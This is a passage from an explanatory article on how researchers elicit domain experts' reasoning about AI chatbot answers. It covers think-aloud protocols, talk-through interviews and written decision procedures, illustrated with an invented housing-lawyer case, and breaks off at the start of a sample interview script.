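# Eliciting domain experts' reasoning about AI outputs: interviews, surveys and written decision procedures

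## What researchers want from an expert who judges an AI output

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now answer questions that people used to take to a doctor, a lawyer or a psychiatrist. Often only a member of the profession can tell whether such an answer is any good, so the companies and researchers who build and test the models ask professionals to judge the answers. Some of these judgements end up in benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions with a method for scoring the answers. Others become training data. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the developer uses those predictions to train the chatbot. Because experts are slow and expensive, some teams also use their judgements to set up an automated judge, a language model that scores other models' answers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured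 Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 separate criteria for 5,000 dialogues for HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. The survey names cost as the basic limit on work of this kind.

A scenario is one item that an expert judges, usually a user's prompt and the model's response. The verdict is the expert's overall judgement of the response, given as a score, a pass or fail, or a preference for one response over another. Verdicts are fairly easy to collect, but a reader cannot tell from the verdict alone why the expert gave it.

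### An invented case: the withheld deposit

Suppose a tenant tells a chatbot that he moved out six weeks ago and that his landlord is keeping the whole deposit because of scratches on the floor. He asks what to do. The chatbot replies that a landlord may deduct for damage but not for ordinary wear, that the law allows thirty days for returning the money, and that the tenant should send a written demand and sue if that fails. It includes a draft letter but does not ask where he lives, or whether he and the landlord signed a report on the flat's condition when he moved in. A housing lawyer then reviews the answer.

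If she takes part in a survey, the researcher gets a number. She reads the answer and ticks 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. This takes her a couple of minutes, so she can rate many scenarios on the same form. But if she ticks 3 because the question about the move-in report is missing, and a colleague ticks 3 because he finds the letter too aggressive, the two lawyers will appear to agree in the data.

In a think-aloud session, the expert voices her thoughts as she reads, and the researcher asks no questions and only reminds her to keep talking. The transcript records what she noticed, in order: "Wear and tear, fine. Thirty days... where is this? It doesn't know where he lives. Letter's good, actually. No, hang on, it's sending him to court and nobody has looked at the move-in report." The deadline bothered her first, and she thought of the report only at the end, after she had begun to like the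 answer. Because the researcher didn't ask, we can't learn from the transcript why the report matters so much to her.

In a talk-through, the interviewer asks the expert what would have changed her mind. She replies that she would have raised the AI's answer to a 4 if it had opened by asking where the tenant lives. If the tenant had mentioned a signed report that already listed the scratches, the letter would have been exactly right and she would have given it a 5. If he had owed rent, she would have given it a 2, because a demand letter might provoke a claim from the landlord. Her replies cover scenarios she was never shown, which might rarely come up in a think-aloud.

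A decision procedure is an ordered set of questions that leads from a scenario to a verdict. Working with a researcher, the lawyer might arrive at this one:

1. Does the right advice depend on a fact that the tenant has not given? If no, go to question 3.
2. Does the response ask for that fact, or explain how the advice changes with it? If no, fail.
3. Is every deadline and legal rule in the response correct for the place where the tenant lives? If no, fail.
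4. Does the response push the tenant towards a step that is hard to take back? If yes, fail; if no, pass.

The chatbot's answer fails at question 2 of the procedure, but the lawyer gave the same answer a middling 3. The score alone would not have revealed this conflict, and someone now has to decide whether the procedure is too strict or her score was too high.

### The verdict, the reasons and the rule

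Researchers may want an expert's verdict, the reasons behind it, or a rule that other people can apply. A company choosing between two versions of a chatbot may need only verdicts. If lawyers prefer the second version eight times in ten, that is probably enough to decide. A team that wants to repair the chatbot needs reasons, because an engineer can't work out what to change from a score alone. A team with ten thousand new scenarios to score needs a rule that raters or an automated judge can apply without the lawyer's help.

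Turning one of these into another takes work. The lawyer's complaint about the move-in report has to be generalised into something like question 1 before it is useful for an eviction or a disputed repair, and some of what she knows may be lost in the process. Nor can the reasons be recovered from the rule. A rater can follow the four questions without knowing why a move-in report matters, and will be stuck when a tenant's situation is one the questions don't cover.

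Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) ran into the same division in their study of legal chatbots, *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*. They first used software to label 26,910 responses from 23 models. One label recorded whether the response gave advice of the kind that courts reserve for lawyers, and the other whether it referred the user to a lawyer or other legal help. They found that 58.4 per cent of the responses gave such advice. Four attorneys then each read ten conversations in their own field (immigration, foreclosure or personal injury) and described what was helpful or harmful in them. The attorneys pointed out that the chatbots failed to ask for essential facts and then invited users to rely on the advice anyway. They raised this rather than made-up citations, which are lawyers' usual complaint about chatbots. Neither label covered this fault, so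 labelling more responses would not have revealed it. Forty conversations are too few to establish how common the fault is, so a researcher who wanted to know would have to count it using a new label.

### Tacit knowledge

Much of what experts know is tacit, meaning that they use it reliably but cannot readily put it into words. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a study of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could spot infants with a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. At first, the nurses could not explain how they did it. The researchers, Crandall and Getchell-Reiter, then asked them about specific incidents, one at a time, and identified a range of cues from their accounts. Some of the cues had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.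 A follow-up with nurses from another hospital confirmed the findings and led to a training programme.

Kahneman and Klein adopt Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition. A cue in the situation calls up something stored in memory, which provides the answer. A small child recognises a dog in the same way and would struggle to name the cues. An expert may therefore have excellent grounds for a verdict and still explain them poorly. Worse, she may give a fluent explanation that has little to do with how she reached the verdict. Kahneman and Klein take it as established that people cannot be relied on to explain their own decisions accurately, and they treat interviews as evidence from which a researcher infers the reasoning.

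The nurses' case also suggests asking experts about particular cases, because questions about particular infants drew out a good deal that a question about general principles did not. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to AI outputs in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*. They work with Forum AI, an organisation that builds automated judges from the judgements of expert panels. Over several hundred hours of interviews, they showed experts actual AI-written answers and asked about the cues, comparisons and counterfactuals behind each judgement. "What would have changed your mind?" is an example of a counterfactual question.

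### What the reasons are for

One use of an expert's reasoning is to write rubrics. A rubric is a written set of criteria or rating scales with instructions for applying them, and a criterion is one stated property that a response should have, such as "asks where the tenant lives". *From Cases to Criteria* (2026) complains that a judge who returns only a score or a preference reveals little about why one response is better. It proposes mining old expert-written rubrics, because they record what experts checked, but this still requires someone to write the first rubrics. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, followed a university team for twelve weeks as it built a chatbot that advises lecturers on teaching. The team's teaching experts helped write the evaluation criteria but found it hard, partly because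 they knew little about how such models behave, and they tired of the repetitive tasks. The example of the nurses would lead one to expect roughly this difficulty, since judging a response and writing down what makes responses good are different skills, and professions mainly train people in the first.

Researchers need experts' reasons for a similar purpose when they build automated judges. Goldfarb and colleagues compared three judges that flag bad sources in chatbot answers about the news. One was built on their experts' written standards, and AI coding agents devised the other two from a short task description and some examples. The expert-guided judge scored 0.79 for agreement with the experts and the other two scored 0.30 and 0.03, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It is not clear how much of this large gap the experts' reasoning explains, because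 the expert-guided judge also went through repeated rounds of correction against answers that experts had labelled, while the agents saw no labels and had one round of revision. The experts' standards also defined what counted as a bad source. Goldfarb and colleagues call the comparison preliminary and plan to test separately what the expert input contributes.

The third use is to distinguish a mistake from a difference in standards. Suppose a second housing lawyer gives the deposit answer a 5. She may have overlooked that the thirty-day deadline is wrong where the tenant lives, in which case she will probably lower her score once somebody points it out. Or she may think that a tenant who cannot afford a lawyer is better off with a usable letter today than with a list of questions, in which case she has no mistake to correct. Inter-rater agreement, how closely different experts' verdicts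 on the same scenarios match, is equally low in both cases. If the lawyers have different standards, averaging the 3 and the 5 produces a 4, which represents neither lawyer's view.

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) built a procedure around this distinction for the much simpler task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Annotators first explained every label they gave. In a second round, they judged whether each label and its explanation were valid, producing 7,732 judgements on 1,933 explanations for 500 items. The researchers counted a label as legitimate variation if it had a valid explanation, even when other annotators chose differently, and as an error if it didn't.

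Professionals can apply very different standards to the same AI output. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to mental-health prompts. One scale, from 1 to 5, measured how clearly a response marked the limits of what an AI can do. One psychiatrist gave 92 per cent of the responses a 2, including nearly all of those that a colleague gave a 4. In an interview, the first psychiatrist explained that a response deserved a high grade only if it expressly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not from a professional, and that hardly any did. The colleague was content if the response did not present itself as therapy and suggested professional help. Without the interviews, the first psychiatrist's ratings could have looked careless. Both psychiatrists gave these accounts after the rating was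 over, so they may have tidied up their reasoning. Still, the first psychiatrist's account fits the data, because such a strict standard would produce mostly 2s.

### When an expert's judgement deserves trust

None of this is useful if the expert's judgement is poor, and in some fields it is. Kahneman had spent his career on experiments in which professional intuition failed, while Klein had done field studies of fire commanders and others whose intuition succeeded. They expected to disagree, but they agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. First, the environment must have stable, learnable links between cues and what happens next. Second, the person must have had the chance to learn those links through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. A burning building probably gives signs before it collapses, and a commander soon finds out whether he read them correctly. A trader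 has no such signs to learn from, because any public information that could predict a share price has already moved it.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein borrow the example of an early twentieth-century physician whose hunches about which patients on the ward would develop typhoid kept coming true. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease to the patients he suspected would get it.

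Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers disagreed about experts because they had studied different tasks. Those who found that experts performed poorly had mostly studied fields concerned with human behaviour, such as clinical psychology, while those who admired experts had studied fields such as physics, where the objects of study are stable. In his review, accountants, astronomers, test pilots and livestock judges showed real expertise, while stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts did poorly. Physicians, nurses and auditors were good at some parts of their work and bad at others, and Kahneman and Klein suspect that this "fractionated expertise" is normal among professionals. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under conditions that can be specified.

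Researchers cannot establish whether an expert's judgement is correct by asking how sure the expert is. Correct and faulty intuitions feel the same, and Kahneman and Klein conclude that confidence is an unreliable sign of accuracy. Experts are also inconsistent. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose patients from personality-test profiles, then built a statistical model of each clinician's judgements. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians, evidently because a formula, unlike a person, applies the same weights every time. This supports turning judgement into a written rule. But Goldberg could check both the clinicians and the models against independent diagnoses, while most chatbot answers can only be checked against other experts' verdicts.

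### Whether judging chatbot answers provides feedback

Goldfarb and colleagues think the two conditions are arguably met in important tasks in medicine, law, finance and intelligence analysis, and they cite Shanteau in support. However, Shanteau lists intelligence analysts among the poor performers. Goldfarb and colleagues could still be right, since some tasks within the job may be learnable, but they need to make the argument for each task separately.

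Another difficulty is that professionals get their feedback from practising, which is a different activity from judging a chatbot's answer. The housing lawyer has seen how deposit disputes end and has learned which facts decide them, but she has never found out whether a tenant sent a chatbot's letter, misread it, or dropped the matter after the second paragraph. The psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues were in a harder position. The effects of a response on someone in distress may take months to appear, the person rating it sees none of them, and the same words may help one user and harm another. The raters have a slight advantage because a written response doesn't change while they examine it, and Shanteau found that experts do better with things that don't change. But they have to predict how a person will react, and he found experts weak at that.

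Experts can get some feedback from colleagues. Jafari and colleagues began with a 90-minute calibration session in which the psychiatrists rated practice examples and discussed their differences. An expert can learn from such a meeting that she is stricter than the others, but not whether the strict or the lenient rater is right about patients. Goldfarb and colleagues concede a similar limit in their own panels, writing that expert consensus is not objective truth. Outcomes from other settings may help a little. Escher and colleagues built their scenarios from 65 court cases in which someone without a licence had given legal help, and they recorded the harm that followed, such as a deportation or a lost home. These cases provide some record of what bad advice leads to in such situations, although the advice came from people, not chatbots.

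In the deposit case, the lawyer's 3 combines three judgements of very different quality. She says the thirty-day deadline is wrong for the tenant's home, which anyone can look up. She says the move-in report usually decides such disputes, a view based on years of seeing how they end, and a researcher could test it against decided cases. She also says the letter's confident tone would lull a tenant into suing too early. This is a guess about readers she has never observed, and somebody would have to watch tenants use the chatbot to check it. A researcher needs her reasons as well as the score to treat the three judgements differently.

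## Think-aloud protocols and what they can record

A think-aloud protocol is a record of what somebody says while doing a task, such as the housing lawyer's muttered "Thirty days... where is this?" as she reads the chatbot's answer. For much of the twentieth century, psychologists distrusted such records because they associated them with introspection, in which trained observers described the workings of their own minds. Behaviourists had largely driven introspection out of the field. Ericsson and Simon (1980) defended the use of think-aloud protocols in *Verbal Reports as Data*, and later expanded their argument into a book, *Protocol Analysis*, which they revised in 1993.

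Researchers who use think-aloud protocols treat an utterance as behaviour, like an eye movement or a move in a game, and ask what the speaker must have been thinking to produce it. Suppose a researcher asks a woman whether she used subgoals to solve a puzzle, and she says yes. Her answer proves little, because she could say yes without remembering anything. But if she remarks, unprompted, that she wants to finish the top row first, and her next moves do finish it, the remark is hard to explain unless she had that subgoal in mind.

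### What a person can report

The theory rests on a simple model of memory. Short-term memory, which many psychologists now call working memory, holds the few things a person is attending to, perhaps four at a time. She can put these into words. Some also pass into long-term memory, from which she may or may not retrieve them later. She cannot report anything that never had her attention, however much it influenced her. Ericsson and Simon illustrate this with arithmetic. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in her head will hold 315 in mind on the way to 765 and can say so, but someone who adds 3 and 4 gets 7 without any steps to report.

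They then distinguish three levels of report by how much work a person must do between having a thought and saying it:

- **Level 1: speaking thoughts that are already in words.** The lawyer reads "thirty days" and says "thirty days".
- **Level 2: putting other thoughts into words.** She pictures the scratched floor, or has a vague sense that the letter is too sharp, and finds words for it. This takes time, but she attends to nothing she wasn't attending to already.
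- **Level 3: explaining, justifying or selecting.** Someone asks her why the letter bothers her, and she has to come up with a reason. On the way she may notice something in the letter that she had missed.

An instruction to report only certain thoughts is easy to mistake for a think-aloud instruction. Ericsson and Simon mention experiments in which drivers had to report every traffic hazard they saw, and they put these at Level 3 because the drivers must keep checking their thoughts against the request. By the same logic, "say aloud every legal error you notice" is not a think-aloud instruction. It makes the lawyer look for errors, which may change how she reads the answer.

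The phrase "talk aloud" also appears in the literature and usually means Level 1 speech. *Protocol analysis as a tool for behavior analysis* (Austin and Delaney, 1998), for example, reviews ways of collecting valid "talk-aloud" reports. The term is unrelated to a talk-through. Software usability testers often say "thinking aloud" even when they also ask for explanations, so it helps to check what a researcher asked people to do before relying on the label.

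The theory makes a different prediction for each level. Speaking thoughts that are already in words should change nothing. Putting other thoughts into words may slow a person down but should not change the course of her thinking. Explaining her thoughts may change them. Ericsson and Simon also observe that people who simply think aloud rarely mention their motives or reasons, which is a serious limitation for anyone who wants an expert's rationale.

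### Running a session

A session begins with a warm-up, because talking while reading feels odd at first. The researcher gives the expert a similar but easier task, perhaps reading a chatbot's answer about a parking fine, and lets her practise for between a few minutes and a quarter of an hour. If she still can't think aloud, it is better to end the session, because the protocol would be full of silences.

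The researcher then asks the lawyer to "try to say everything that goes through your mind" and tells her that she doesn't need to explain anything. The wording matters because "Tell me what you think" sounds like a request for an opinion, and a lawyer, who gives opinions professionally, will readily give a polished one instead of a stream of thought.

She then reads and judges the scenario. The researcher says nothing except to remind her to keep talking, even if she gets the law wrong. Software can also give these reminders. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Prystawski and colleagues (2025) had people think aloud at home while playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers to make 24. Every 20 seconds, a program checked the microphone for speech and prompted anyone who had gone quiet to say more.

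The researcher records the session and transcribes all of it, including pauses, false starts and remarks that seem irrelevant. Someone tidying the transcript of the deposit case would cut the lawyer's "No, hang on" first, but it marks the moment she turned against the answer.

To analyze the transcript, the researcher first splits it into segments that each hold roughly one thought. "Wear and tear, fine" is one segment and "Thirty days... where is this?" is another. The researcher then writes a coding scheme, a list of defined categories such as "checks a legal rule", "notices a missing fact", "judges the tone" and "predicts what the tenant will do". Two people independently assign the segments to categories, preferably without knowing what score the lawyer gave, and then compare their results. They will probably disagree about "It's sending him to court and nobody has looked at the move-in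 report", since it mentions both a missing fact and a likely consequence. They may split that segment in two, or sharpen the definitions and start again. If two careful people still can't agree on what the lawyer was doing at that point, any count based on the codes is unreliable.

### Whether thinking aloud changes the thinking

Researchers usually test the theory's predictions by giving two groups the same task and having only one of them talk. In an experiment by Karpf that Ericsson and Simon describe, 40 people thought aloud while working out which feature of a pair of letters was the correct one, and 20 worked in silence. The talkers solved about as many problems but took about 50 per cent longer. Newell and Simon compared seven people who thought aloud while looking for logic proofs with 64 who had worked silently on the same two problems elsewhere. Both groups tried much the same steps,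 including the same dead ends, about equally often.

Asking for reasons, by contrast, can improve performance. Gagné and Smith used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. Some players had to give a reason for every move while they practised with two to five disks. When they went on to six disks, they needed fewer moves and less time than players who had not given reasons. Wilder and Harvey repeated the experiment with a group who stated their reasons silently, and these players improved just as much as those who spoke. Searching for a reason seems to change how people think, whether or not they say it aloud.

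These experiments were small, and Ericsson and Simon conceded that the evidence was modest. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) later pooled 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who spoke during a task with people who did it silently. Thinking aloud had an average effect on performance of r = –0.03, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. People who had to describe or explain what they were doing performed better than the silent groups. Every form of speaking tended to make the tasks take longer. Ericsson was testing his own theory, however, and an average near zero could hide opposite effects in different tasks. Some later experiments found that thinking aloud hindered people, especially in recognising faces and in solving puzzles that depend on a sudden insight.

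Bisra, Liu and colleagues (2018) reached a related result by pooling 69 comparisons of learners who were prompted to explain the material to themselves with learners who were not. The prompts had an average benefit of 0.55 standard deviations. Such an effect is a problem for a researcher who wants to know how a lawyer normally judges an answer, because repeatedly explaining her reasoning may make the lawyer a better judge than she was before the study.

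More recent experiments support plain thinking aloud. In *Tell Us What You Really Think*, Byrd and colleagues (2023) asked 201 people, some in person and some online, to think aloud while answering test questions that have a tempting wrong answer. One such question might ask what place a runner is in after overtaking the person in second. The correct answer is second, but many people say first. Thinking aloud did not disrupt performance compared with a control group. The protocols also showed that most people who answered correctly had stopped to reflect, as the test assumes, but some had not, and a few had reflected and still given the tempting wrong answer.

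In the Game of 24 experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues assigned 640 people to think aloud and 60 to play without that instruction. On the same problems, the think-aloud group found the answer in 49 per cent of trials and the other group in 53 per cent, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The think-aloud group also took longer, averaging 125 seconds against 118. The same problems were hard for both groups, so there is no sign that talking led people to solve them differently.

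Ericsson and Simon report an unpublished study by Baranowski that comes closest to expert judgement. Psychologists made clinical judgements from profiles on two occasions. The second time, one group worked as before and the other talked while the experimenter asked questions whenever a judgement seemed to need more explanation. The talking group took two or three times as long. Statistical models of how each psychologist weighed the information also transferred less well between the two occasions in that group, which suggests that talking had changed the weights. Because the experimenter asked questions, the study is better evidence about the dangers of a talk-through than about thinking aloud. It does show that experienced professionals can change how they judge when asked to explain their judgements.

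Most of these experiments measured performance by counting right answers. There is no correct rating to compare the lawyer's 3 with, so we can't tell from her rating whether talking affected it. A researcher could test for an effect by having half the lawyers rate a set of scenarios while thinking aloud and the other half rate them silently, then comparing the scores. Even if the averages match, the researcher could also check whether those who thought aloud were stricter on some kinds of answer and more lenient on others.

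### Reasons that people make up

The best-known criticism of verbal reports, Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), appeared three years before Ericsson and Simon's paper. Nisbett and Wilson set out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it had made a difference when asked about it directly.

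Nisbett and Wilson thought that people answer such questions by working out what would plausibly have caused their choice. As evidence, they cited an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows in which women read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job. The details varied between readers. In some versions, for example, the applicant had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident. The readers rated her and then said how much each detail had affected their ratings. The correlation between their accounts and the real effects was 0.94 for her intelligence, but only 0.14 for how sympathetic she seemed, 0.11 for how flexible she seemed and –0.31 for how much they liked her. People who had never seen the file and guessed how such details would affect them did about as well as the readers on every rating.

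That last result should concern anyone who collects experts' rationales. If a lawyer says she marked an answer down because it cited no statute, and any lawyer who had not seen the answer would have guessed the same, her explanation may be only professional common sense. Nisbett and Wilson propose that we credit people with insight into their own judgement only if their accounts are more accurate than an outsider's guess, which is a demanding test.

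Their evidence has weaknesses, some of which they admit. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and some of the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. A later critique reanalysed the job-applicant data and found clear evidence that the readers had some access to what had influenced them. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who rely on the stocking study are mistaken about what introspection is supposed to be about.

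Ericsson and Simon accepted most of the findings but disputed what they implied. The researchers had asked questions that people could answer without remembering anything. Answering "Why did you take more electric shock than average?" requires a comparison with other people, which nobody's memory of their own thoughts contains. In other studies, researchers asked how somebody would have reacted in a different situation, or for a summary of many trials at once. Ericsson and Simon also said that in most of the studies too much time had passed before the question. This is the weakest part of their reply, because Nisbett and Wilson say that they nearly always asked immediately, often within seconds.

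The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Nisbett and Wilson grant that people know what they are attending to, what they plan, and what intermediate results they have reached, which is what Ericsson and Simon expect to hear in a think-aloud. They disagree about causes, and there Nisbett and Wilson have the stronger case. A shopper who thought aloud in front of the stockings would have talked about the weave and the sheerness. She would have said nothing false about position, but she would not have revealed its effect either. Someone had to compare how often people chose each place on the table to find that effect.

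Thinking aloud is also unlikely to reveal a bias in how experts compare two chatbot answers, such as lawyers favouring whichever answer they read second. To detect that bias, the researcher has to swap the order for half of the lawyers and see whether their preferences change.

What people say during a task fits what they do. Dulany and O'Connell had people sort cards while stating the rule they were following. According to Ericsson and Simon, in 34,408 trials people put only 11 cards somewhere other than where their stated rule required. Sorting cards by a rule is far simpler than reviewing legal advice, so we can't expect so close a match from the housing lawyer. But the result suggests that people go wrong mainly when they explain the causes of what they did, and much less when they comment on a task while doing it.

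### Why experts may have little to say

Practice makes a skill faster and harder to report. Ericsson and Simon compare the change to compiling a computer program, which makes it run quickly but hides the intermediate steps. A trainee lawyer may go through the deposit answer one rule at a time, asking herself whether scratches count as ordinary wear. The experienced lawyer sees scratches on a floor and says "fine". She may have used more knowledge than the trainee, but her protocol will be shorter, so a researcher who judged expertise by transcript length would wrongly rate the trainee as more expert.

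Dean and Martin found experimental evidence for this. They had people learn pairs of words that could be linked through a word from earlier lists, and most reported using such links. In a group that kept practising after mastering the list, fewer people reported any. Similarly, De Groot observed that chess grandmasters often did not say what about a position had led them straight to a move. The neonatal nurses, who at first could not explain how they spotted infections, would probably have produced protocols with little detail too.

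People under heavy mental load tend to stop talking, often just when they are changing their approach to a problem. A think-aloud is therefore likely to be patchy for the hardest scenarios, as well as sparse for routine ones. Scenarios that make an expert slow down without overwhelming her should give the fullest record. For the housing lawyer, this could mean a deposit dispute with one unusual feature, such as a landlord who has sold the flat.

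When experts judge an AI output, the protocol may also overrepresent whatever is unfamiliar to them. The lawyer applies housing law out of habit, but reviewing chatbots is new to her. If the theory is right, she will talk more about the odd phrasing, the cheerful tone and the draft letter nobody asked for than about the law. She may give her legal assessment in a word or two, even if it determines most of her score. How often experts mention something would then be a poor guide to how much it matters to them.

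Ericsson and Simon endorse the psychologist Karl Duncker's old rule that a protocol is fairly reliable about what it contains but not about what it leaves out. If the lawyer never mentions the tenant's right to interest on the deposit, she may have overlooked it, considered it silently, or dismissed it so quickly that she never became aware of it. A retrospective report, an account she gives after she has finished judging, can fill some of these gaps. The best time to ask for one is right after each scenario, while part of her reasoning is still in short-term memory. If the researcher waits until she has reviewed twenty answers and then asks how she generally reviews them, she is likely to describe how a lawyer ought to do it. Questions about particular passages can recover more, but they lead her and belong in the talk-through.

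Researchers can measure how much a written account leaves out. In an experiment by Wilson that Ericsson and Simon describe, people learned to recognise examples of a concept, wrote down the rule they were using, and sorted a set of test items. A week later they sorted the items again from their written rules, and so did people who had not taken part. The participants' second sorts matched the newcomers' sorts better than they matched their own original ones. So the participants had known more when they first sorted the items than they had written down, although all the sorts agreed fairly well. The rules averaged only about eight words, and longer ones might have captured more. A researcher could try the same with the housing lawyer by having her score twenty answers, write down how she did it, and score them again a month later using only her notes.

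### Transcribing and coding by software

Hand coding has kept most think-aloud studies small, and the classic studies often used transcripts from just one person or a handful. Wurgaft and colleagues tested whether software could code transcripts from hundreds of people. They collected 6,400 trials from 640 players who thought aloud, and analysed 4,947 trials from 541 of them. In most of the excluded trials, the player had said nothing relevant to the game. Such trials made up nearly a fifth of the total despite the microphone checks, which suggests that much of the time spent on unsupervised think-alouds is wasted.

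A speech-recognition program produced the transcripts. A language model then turned each one into a diagram of the player's search. Each point in the diagram is a set of numbers still available, and each line is an operation the player considered. If a player said "eight times three is twenty-four, but then I've got two left over", the model would draw a line from the starting numbers to the set that remains after the multiplication. The researchers gave the model ten worked examples and had a second program check each diagram for mistakes, such as wrong arithmetic. If the second program found a mistake, the model tried again, up to five times.

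To check the quality of the coding, two of the researchers coded 50 randomly chosen trials by hand. They measured agreement by counting the changes needed to turn one coder's diagram into another's, adjusted for the size of the diagrams. All seven language models they tried agreed with the two humans less well than the humans agreed with each other. The best models came fairly close, and the researchers call the agreement moderate. Their measure does not correct for chance agreement, so it cannot be compared with the scores for Forum AI's judges. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

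Each human coder needed about eight and a quarter hours to code 50 trials. At that rate, the whole set would take 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model finally used, coded it in under two hours for $74.

Players solved only 20 per cent of the problems that required division, against 59 per cent of the rest. Of the players who failed a division problem, 47 per cent had never tried dividing, as far as the diagrams show. The coded transcripts therefore suggest, as scores could not, that many of them failed because they did not think of dividing, which a teacher would address differently from bad arithmetic. Duncker's rule applies here too, since some players may have considered division without saying so.

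A team that evaluates chatbots would like the same information about its experts, such as whether a lawyer who approved a bad answer had asked herself where the tenant lived. However, the players in this study were people in the United States with at least a secondary education, recruited online rather than for domain expertise, and their game had four operations and a fixed goal. Even for that game, the diagrams could not represent a remark like "There has to be some multiplication here." A program can verify that eight times three is 24, but it cannot verify in the same way whether a lawyer who says "where is this?" is objecting to the missing location or has lost her place on the page.

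Automatic transcription is easier to borrow than automatic coding, provided that somebody corrects the legal or medical terms. Before software could code the experts' transcripts, two people who know the field would have to code a sample by hand. The software can be tested against their coding only if they agree with each other. They might then let it code the rest once it matches them about as well as they match each other, a standard that none of the seven models met in the Game of 24.

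## Talk-through interviews about specific outputs

In a talk-through, when the housing lawyer mutters "where is this?" over the chatbot's answer, the interviewer can ask her what she means, either while she reviews the answer or just afterwards. Such questions can draw out things she would not mention on her own, such as what she looked for and didn't find. They can also suggest ideas she didn't have, so their timing and wording matter a great deal.

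### The Critical Decision Method

Psychologists developed interviews of this kind decades before today's chatbots. Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor (1989), in *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge*, described an interview about a real event in which the expert had to make difficult decisions. They adapted it from John Flanagan's critical incident technique, published in 1954, and added questions about the cues the expert noticed, the distinctions she drew and what struck her as typical. Klein and colleagues had used the method with fire commanders, tank platoon leaders, paramedics, engineers and computer programmers.

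The interviewer goes over the same event several times. Suppose a fire commander ordered his crew out of a house shortly before the floor collapsed. In the first pass, he tells the whole story without interruption. In the second, the interviewer tells the story back to him. Together they put the events on a timeline, correct mistakes and mark the points where he could have acted differently.

In the third pass, the interviewer asks the commander about those points one at a time. What could he see, hear and feel? Had he been in a similar situation before? What was he trying to achieve, and what other options did he consider? He may now recall that the floor felt warm through his boots, a detail he left out of the first telling. In the last pass, the interviewer changes the facts. Would he have ordered the crew out if the floor had been cool but the smoke thicker? What would a commander in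 his first year have done?

The order of the passes helps keep the interviewer's questions from shaping the story. If the interviewer had opened by asking about the floor, the commander might have built his whole account around it.

In *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, a report for the US Army, Klein and MacGregor (1988) explain why unusual events are worth looking for. Any trained doctor can handle most of the problems doctors see, and expertise shows mainly in the rare ones that the textbook doesn't cover. An interview about a routine case may therefore record only what a trainee already knows.

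They also warn that the right people are hard to find. The best experts are often too busy for long interviews, and some dislike talking about their work. Rank and years of service are poor guides to skill. Experts may also avoid contradicting one another in public for professional reasons, which is a reason to interview the housing lawyer and her colleagues separately before bringing them together.

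The method produces lists of critical cues, diagrams of how the expert's understanding of the situation developed, and a classification of the decisions. These outputs don't establish that the cues are the right ones. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter used similar questions with neonatal nurses and could check the cues against other sources, so their study is good evidence for the approach.

### From fires to AI outputs

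*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) describes an early study with people who test language models. Six experts, who had each researched the social effects of algorithms for more than seven years, thought aloud as they tried to make a sentiment classifier fail, and the study team asked clarifying questions. The classifier labels a text as positive or negative, a far simpler output than a chatbot's advice. Each session lasted about an hour. After a 15-minute demonstration, the experts spent 20 minutes looking for failures from scratch and another 20 building on failures that the team showed them.

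When Rastogi and colleagues coded the transcripts, they found two strategies. Sometimes the experts started from weaknesses they already knew about, such as negation, sarcasm or stereotypes about religion. At other times they started from a surprising mistake and guessed at the rule behind it. One expert noticed that the program labelled "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive, and suspected it would fail whenever good news came before bad. A list of the failures would not have included that guess, which the next tester can use to decide what to try.

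The researchers turned the two strategies into five fill-in-the-blank templates for generating test cases. Six software practitioners then used the improved tool, and 37 per cent of the failures they found came directly from the templates. This suggests the templates were useful, but nobody worked without them for comparison, and the study did not compare the interviews with another way of learning the experts' strategies.

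Interviewing a lawyer about a chatbot's answer is in some ways easier than interviewing a commander about a fire, because the commander has to remember what happened, while the lawyer still has the text in front of her and can point to the sentence that annoyed her. The interview's timeline becomes the order in which she read the answer. The interview can also begin seconds after she judges the answer, before she forgets much of her reasoning.

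An interviewer can adapt the passes by first asking the expert to read the response, give a verdict and explain the reasons for it. The expert then compares the response with another one and says what change would reverse her verdict, much as experts did in Goldfarb and colleagues' interviews for Forum AI.

Unusual scenarios are again the best choice, and those that experts have already disagreed about are especially promising. The researcher who observed the university chatbot team for Szymanski and colleagues regularly talked to people right after events such as a rubric change or conflicting scores.

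### A sample script

A talk-through about the deposit answer could use these questions, with the interviewer adding follow-ups:

1. "Please read the tenant's question and this answer. Write down a score from 1 to 5, or 'not sure', before you tell me anything."
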